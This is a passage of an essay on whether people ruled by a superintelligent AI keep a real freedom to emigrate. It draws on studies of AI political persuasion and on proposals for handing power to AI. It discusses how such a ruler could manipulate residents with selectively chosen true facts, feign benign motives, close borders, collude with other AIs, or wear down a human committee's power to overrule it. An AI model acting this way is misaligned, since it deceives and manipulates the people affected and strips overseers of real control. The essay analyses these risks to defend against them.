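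*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointing out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. A war or a chip shortage could interrupt that progress, but a resident deciding whether to leave could hardly count on either.

Even if the gloomier predictions are right, the emigrant has escaped the ruler's authority. A neighbouring state does not govern her by raising the price of her heating, just as the United States does not govern Mexicans when its interest rates affect their mortgages. But effective exit requires a destination that is acceptable as well as independent, and the superintelligence could make every destination worse without giving anyone there an order.

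### What leavers and their children lose

Good government increases what people lose by leaving, and paying for their journeys barely reduces that loss. A benevolent ruler could reduce it more by sharing its knowledge. Goldstein and Salib note that scientific discoveries are non-rival, meaning one person's use of them leaves no less for others. The superintelligence could therefore publish a cure for kidney failure without making life in the territory any worse for the man on dialysis. Foreign hospitals could then offer the cure, and he could leave without losing his treatment.

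Some treatments would be harder to export than a published cure. If a foreign hospital could not make the drug a patient needed, he would depend on monthly deliveries from the ruler he had left. If he had moved somewhere with no government, there would be no hospital to use a published cure.

People who leave might also lose their relationship with the superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI can supply patience, affection, tutoring and therapy on a scale that people cannot, and that a growing number of users describe AI models as close friends. A resident who relied on the superintelligence as her therapist and best friend would lose both by leaving, unless it kept talking to her abroad, in which case she would still be under its influence.

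A nine-year-old can't decide whether to leave, so her parents decide for her. If they stay, she may never learn skills that are useful elsewhere, however good her school is. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in learning work they think AI will soon do. If machines did the nursing in the territory, few teenagers there would see a reason to train as nurses, even if a nursing qualification was their best chance of a foreign visa.

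If a child's parents leave, she loses access to the territory's medicine without having chosen to. If they leave to live without any ruler, she could later die in a childbirth that any of the territory's hospitals would have handled safely. To give her a fair chance, the ruler would have to let her move back as an adult, whatever her parents had said about it when they left.

The superintelligence could easily readmit people, since it does not need their labour and treating another patient would take few of its resources. But a promise of readmission encourages people to leave only if they believe it. If the man on dialysis thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the ruler would refuse to take him back, he might sensibly decide not to try a foreign clinic.

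### A judgement the ruler has not shaped

Someone with a good place to go may still stay if her ruler talks her out of leaving. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can change people's minds in conversation. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns in which the model tried to persuade them. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

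They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. Among some participants they contacted a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive setups, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

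AI also outperforms skilled human persuaders. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study of 12,988 people in which all four commercial models tested changed views about immigration more than human persuasion did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against tougher opponents, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the results for political attitudes.

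| Human persuaders | How far they moved people's views, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seemed to win by saying more. It wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

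The ruler in the standing example does not lie, but these results suggest that it wouldn't need to. If a resident was thinking of leaving, it could tell her forty true facts about foreign hospitals and omit the ten that would have encouraged her to go. The effects did fade over the next five to ten months, the AI's from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' to a level the researchers could no longer detect. But participants usually had only a short conversation with a stranger, whereas the superintelligence could talk to residents every day.

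Emigrating is an action, and changing people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested AI persuasion on 14,779 British adults. In two experiments, talking to an AI made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

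An AI's ability to persuade people to sign a petition is weak evidence that it could persuade someone to emigrate, because signing takes only a minute. Persuading a contented resident to stay would probably be easier, because she only has to carry on as before.

People can resist some of this influence. In a study of 3,208 Americans, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent. Telling people which side the model would take gave no detectable extra protection. Foreign broadcasters could warn residents in the human-governed variant, but residents in the single-ruler variant would depend on the ruler to warn them about itself.

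The residents might also ask the ruler to discuss emigration only in short, slow messages, since this removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, which Cleo Nardo posted in August 2026, describes a more ambitious hypothetical safeguard. Before reading an essay that an AI recommends, a person can ask how much it would raise her "manipulation factor", an official score that reflects how much AI reasoning about human minds, including hers, went into the recommendation. The AI must choose from a fixed list of ten million essays. Choosing one takes about 23 bits of information, because doubling 23 times gives roughly eight million. An essay that the AI wrote for her could fit her weaknesses far more precisely.

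No such score exists, and to calculate one for a superintelligence, officials would have to recognise forms of manipulation that it understood better than they did. Protections that worked in the experiments might also fail in the territory, because the experiments used models far weaker than a superintelligence.

### A border the ruler can close

In the best case of the human-governed variant, the neighbours are prosperous democracies that welcome immigrants, the ruler has published its medicines, and residents hear plenty of independent advice. Even then, the ruler could close the border at any time.

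If nobody can stop a superintelligent ruler, residents keep their freedom to leave only as long as the ruler allows it, and the same is true of their hospitals and their safety. An open border is then one of the ways the ruler has chosen to use its power, rather than a limit on that power.

This also weakens the argument from consent. Even if staying expresses consent while the border is open, it stops doing so once the ruler closes the border. At best, then, an open border gives the ruler a right to govern that ends when the border closes, and nobody could do anything if the ruler kept governing without that right.

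The ruler is also most likely to close the border when people most need to leave. It would rarely have a reason to trap residents while it still cared about them, but if its aims changed, it might want to keep them in or stop them from telling foreigners what had happened.

A superintelligence could close the border using only its own machines, while a democratic parliament would need judges to accept its decision and guards to turn families back. Kulveit and colleagues stress that human police and soldiers can refuse orders, which restrains even dictators. Getting enough people to cooperate also takes time, during which others can leave. So even if, as a defender could reply, every right is insecure to some degree, the right to leave is less secure under the superintelligence. Residents can reasonably want closing the border to require the cooperation of others who don't answer to the ruler,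 and to take long enough for people to get out, though they can't reasonably demand a border that nobody could ever close.

Goldstein and Salib discuss a similar problem in the history of democracy, using a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When the poor are close to revolt, the rich want to calm them by promising higher taxes and more generous payments. The poor don't believe the promise, because the rich can break it once the danger has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because poorer voters can then help set taxes and the vote is hard to take back. By the same reasoning, the superintelligence could make its promise credible by giving somebody else the power to keep the border open, even if the superintelligence later tried to close it.

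### Several AI systems

Another AI could guarantee the residents' freedom to leave. In the March 2026 post *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo imagines diverse models from different companies monitoring one another, so that things go wrong only if all of them collude. Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing decisions to different AI systems, provided they reach some consensus. The residents could apply this idea to the border by giving five systems control of it and letting any one of them keep it open.

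Whether this makes them much safer depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a one-in-ten chance of coming to favour an unjust closure. If the chances are independent, all five will favour it only once in 100,000 cases. But suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw that would make them all favour it. The total risk is then slightly over 2 per cent, and adding five more systems with the same flaw would hardly reduce it. Companies that trained their systems on similar data, or copied one another's methods, could easily produce such a flaw.

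Each system would also need enough power to stop the others. If one controlled the police and the other four had only votes, it could ignore them.

The residents would still be trusting machines, as Kokotajlo accepts. But their position would be better than under a single ruler, even by Pettit's standards, because five systems that had never combined would be more like the strangers in his café than like a master. This holds only while the systems remain separate, since the residents would in effect have one ruler again if the systems coordinated everything they did.

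### Land that people can defend

People could also keep some territory for themselves, with the means to defend it. Adelstein's proposal that humans keep the solar system would give them plenty of room. But if AI systems controlled the rest of the universe, people would keep the solar system only as long as those systems respected the agreement.

Human soldiers with human-designed weapons probably couldn't hold off a superintelligence. If the people who left used an equally capable AI to defend themselves, they would have to trust that AI instead. They might still be better off, since the two AIs could restrain each other and the defending AI would not have to govern anyone. But the defending AI could take over their refuge at any time.

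Deterring a superintelligence requires less power than defeating it. Goldstein and Salib mention Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that new technology may put very destructive weapons within ordinary people's reach. If so, leaders might have more to fear from citizens than they do now, and a small human state might protect itself by threatening enough damage that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile. However, a weapon that could seriously damage the superintelligence could also kill many of the ten million people who depended on it, so the state might have to threaten them to keep their refuge safe.

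The superintelligence could also take over a neighbouring democracy that served as a refuge without attacking it. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI systems are cheap to copy and that their makers can shape their preferences. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could win elections, so the superintelligence could gain control by supplying voters. They suggest excluding AIs that merely do their owners' bidding, capping the total AI share of the vote, or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. A country that offered refuge would probably need some such rule in its constitution.

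The citizens of a democracy outside the superintelligence's rule would also have to agree to admit people who leave. Such a democracy could keep the superintelligence out and still refuse the man on dialysis.

### A ruler that could not want to close the border

If engineers could ensure that the ruler would never want to trap anyone, residents would not need a rival power to guarantee their freedom to leave. But they would need to know what the ruler's motives are and that those motives will last. Fifty years of open borders would not prove this, because the ruler could be pretending.

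Fixed motives are also hard to combine with the case for a reflective ruler. Adelstein thinks locking in the values of any one generation would be terrible. But a ruler that stayed open to moral argument might be persuaded to close the border. For example, it might conclude that parents who take their children away from its hospitals wrong the children so badly that it should stop the parents from leaving. If it could act on that conclusion, its commitment to keeping the border open would not be fixed.

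The ruler's makers could permanently fix only its commitment to let residents leave, and let its other values develop. This seems much less dangerous than locking in a whole morality, because an open border leaves later generations with more choices. Goldstein and Salib doubt that people making a bargain would want AI to enforce it very strongly and for a very long time, since contracts and laws can already bind them for as long as they like. The residents have better reason to want a lasting commitment, because no court could enforce a law against their ruler.

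Even a single fixed rule would need interpreting. The ruler might have to decide whether to let a murder suspect leave before his trial, or let a traveller leave during an epidemic. A ruler with no discretion would have to let both go, but one with discretion could gradually close the border while sincerely believing that it was keeping to the rule.

### Many governments instead of one

Goldstein and Salib would rather avoid having a single ruler. They ask whether the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold in a distant future full of AI and space colonies, and argue that markets and democracy should govern even then.

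One argument for markets is that they reveal knowledge people can't put into words. A renter may not know how much she values a quieter flat until she sees the rents. A superintelligent planner could process information better than any market, but it could get some of that information only from the choices people make. In theory, well-functioning competitive markets also reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A planner could not improve on that for everyone, though it might reach a similar result with fewer resources.

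Goldstein and Salib think one argument for democracy will weaken, because pooling voters' judgements will add less accuracy when technology makes individual predictions very good. Other arguments should hold up. Leaders who need millions of supporters will still find it cheaper to provide public goods than to bribe each one. Elections will still let people correct mistakes, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This will matter more if bad rulers can live for centuries. Compromise will also become more valuable as the goals of humans and various kinds of AI diverge.

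Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread over a great many planets, some of them fairly isolated and mostly self-governing. Large regions agree to basic rules for peaceful relations, and there are many levels of federation, with weaker requirements at the broader levels. This arrangement would suit a scheme for exit, although they don't present it as one. Someone who disliked her planet's government could move to another planet, and no single body would closely govern both. The arrangement resembles Nozick's framework, but Goldstein and Salib rely on democracy for much of what Nozick left to the freedom to leave. The distance that makes a planet hard for outsiders to interfere with would also make it hard to leave, and a journey of several decades would permanently separate an emigrant from her friends.

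The superintelligence's defender could object that the territory already has a ruler better than any democracy. Goldstein and Salib answer that policy can't rest on the assumption of a "perfect AI overlord". In their invented comparison, a small group with good morals might seize power and achieve 50 per cent of the best possible outcome, but with only a 20 per cent chance of success. Democracy would certainly achieve 45 per cent. If failure is worth nothing, seizing power achieves 10 per cent on average, far less than democracy. The standing example in effect raises the chance of success from 20 per cent to 100, so the group's strategy would achieve 50 per cent, slightly more than democracy.

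Their argument is therefore a strong reason not to create such a ruler while people are unsure what it would do. It is less useful against a ruler that really is perfect, because their standard for judging institutions is how well people's lives go, not whether anyone has a right to rule.

### Taking power back

Residents would have less need to leave if they could take back power together. In 2026, writers disagreed about whether people could reverse a handoff of power to AI, and whether they should be able to.

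Nardo thinks AI systems might voluntarily hand power back. They might conclude that giving them power was a mistake by human standards, or finish a limited task such as ending an emergency. They might need greater capabilities to make further progress but be unable to make themselves trustworthy at that level. Or they might discover that their values were wrong and honestly admit it. Nardo considers a return of power likely enough that people should keep their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

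One reader replied that keeping the institutions wouldn't be enough, because people learn to judge difficult decisions by making them. If human officials only reviewed the AI's proposals, their comments might sound competent long after they had lost the ability to govern. Nobody would notice while the AI was doing well, and maintaining human skills would look like a waste of money. The territory could limit the damage by letting people run one district themselves. That district's hospitals would probably be worse, but some residents would still know how to run them.

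The legal power to overrule an AI may also make little difference. *Types of Handoff to AIs* describes a scenario in which a human committee can give orders to a superintelligence. Whenever the committee objects, the system patiently explains why the committee is wrong, and the members end up agreeing, until eventually they stop objecting. They have the formal power to take back control but no practical ability to do it, much like Hume's peasant, who is formally free to emigrate.

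Others doubt that people should keep such a power at all. In September 2026, Forethought asked Adelstein whether humans should be able to take back control or should "tie ourselves to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the crew unties him once the danger has passed. Someone who expects voters to make disastrous choices might want to bind them in the same way. But unlike Odysseus, the grandchildren in the territory never chose their restraint, and nobody is due to release them.

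Goldstein and Salib propose that an AI should put its conclusions to the public and defend them like anyone else, with no special power to impose them. They admit that the AI might persuade few people of its stranger ideals. Voters could then reject good advice, which is a real drawback, but people could reverse this kind of handoff without the AI's permission. If the AI must agree to give power back, as in Nardo's cases, the residents depend on its goodwill for their self-government as well as for the open border.

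### What an insecure exit is worth

A right to leave can be valuable even if the ruler might withdraw it. If the programmer hates living under a machine, she can leave now. If the ruler closes the border twenty years later, she will still have spent those years elsewhere, and if she is beyond its reach, the closure won't affect her. Permission to publish is different, because the ruler can withdraw it from someone who has been using it for decades.

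The same insecurity could make people leave too early. A resident who was happy in the territory might emigrate at 30 because she feared she wouldn't be allowed to at 60, much as depositors withdraw their money from a bank they think may fail. A credible guarantee that people could leave later could therefore lead some of them to stay.

The open border would also help a ruler that wanted to govern well, because it could learn things from people's decisions to stay or leave that surveys could miss. The economist Friedrich Hayek, on whom Goldstein and Salib rely, thought that some information comes into existence only when people choose. A man may sincerely say that he would never leave his village, but then his daughter finds a job abroad and he has to decide. If he goes, the ruler learns something that he could not have told it beforehand.

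Closing the border would also give foreign governments, and anyone inside who could still act, reason to think that the ruler had changed. But a superintelligence that turned against its residents could foresee this reaction, so it might leave the border open and rely on persuading them to stay.
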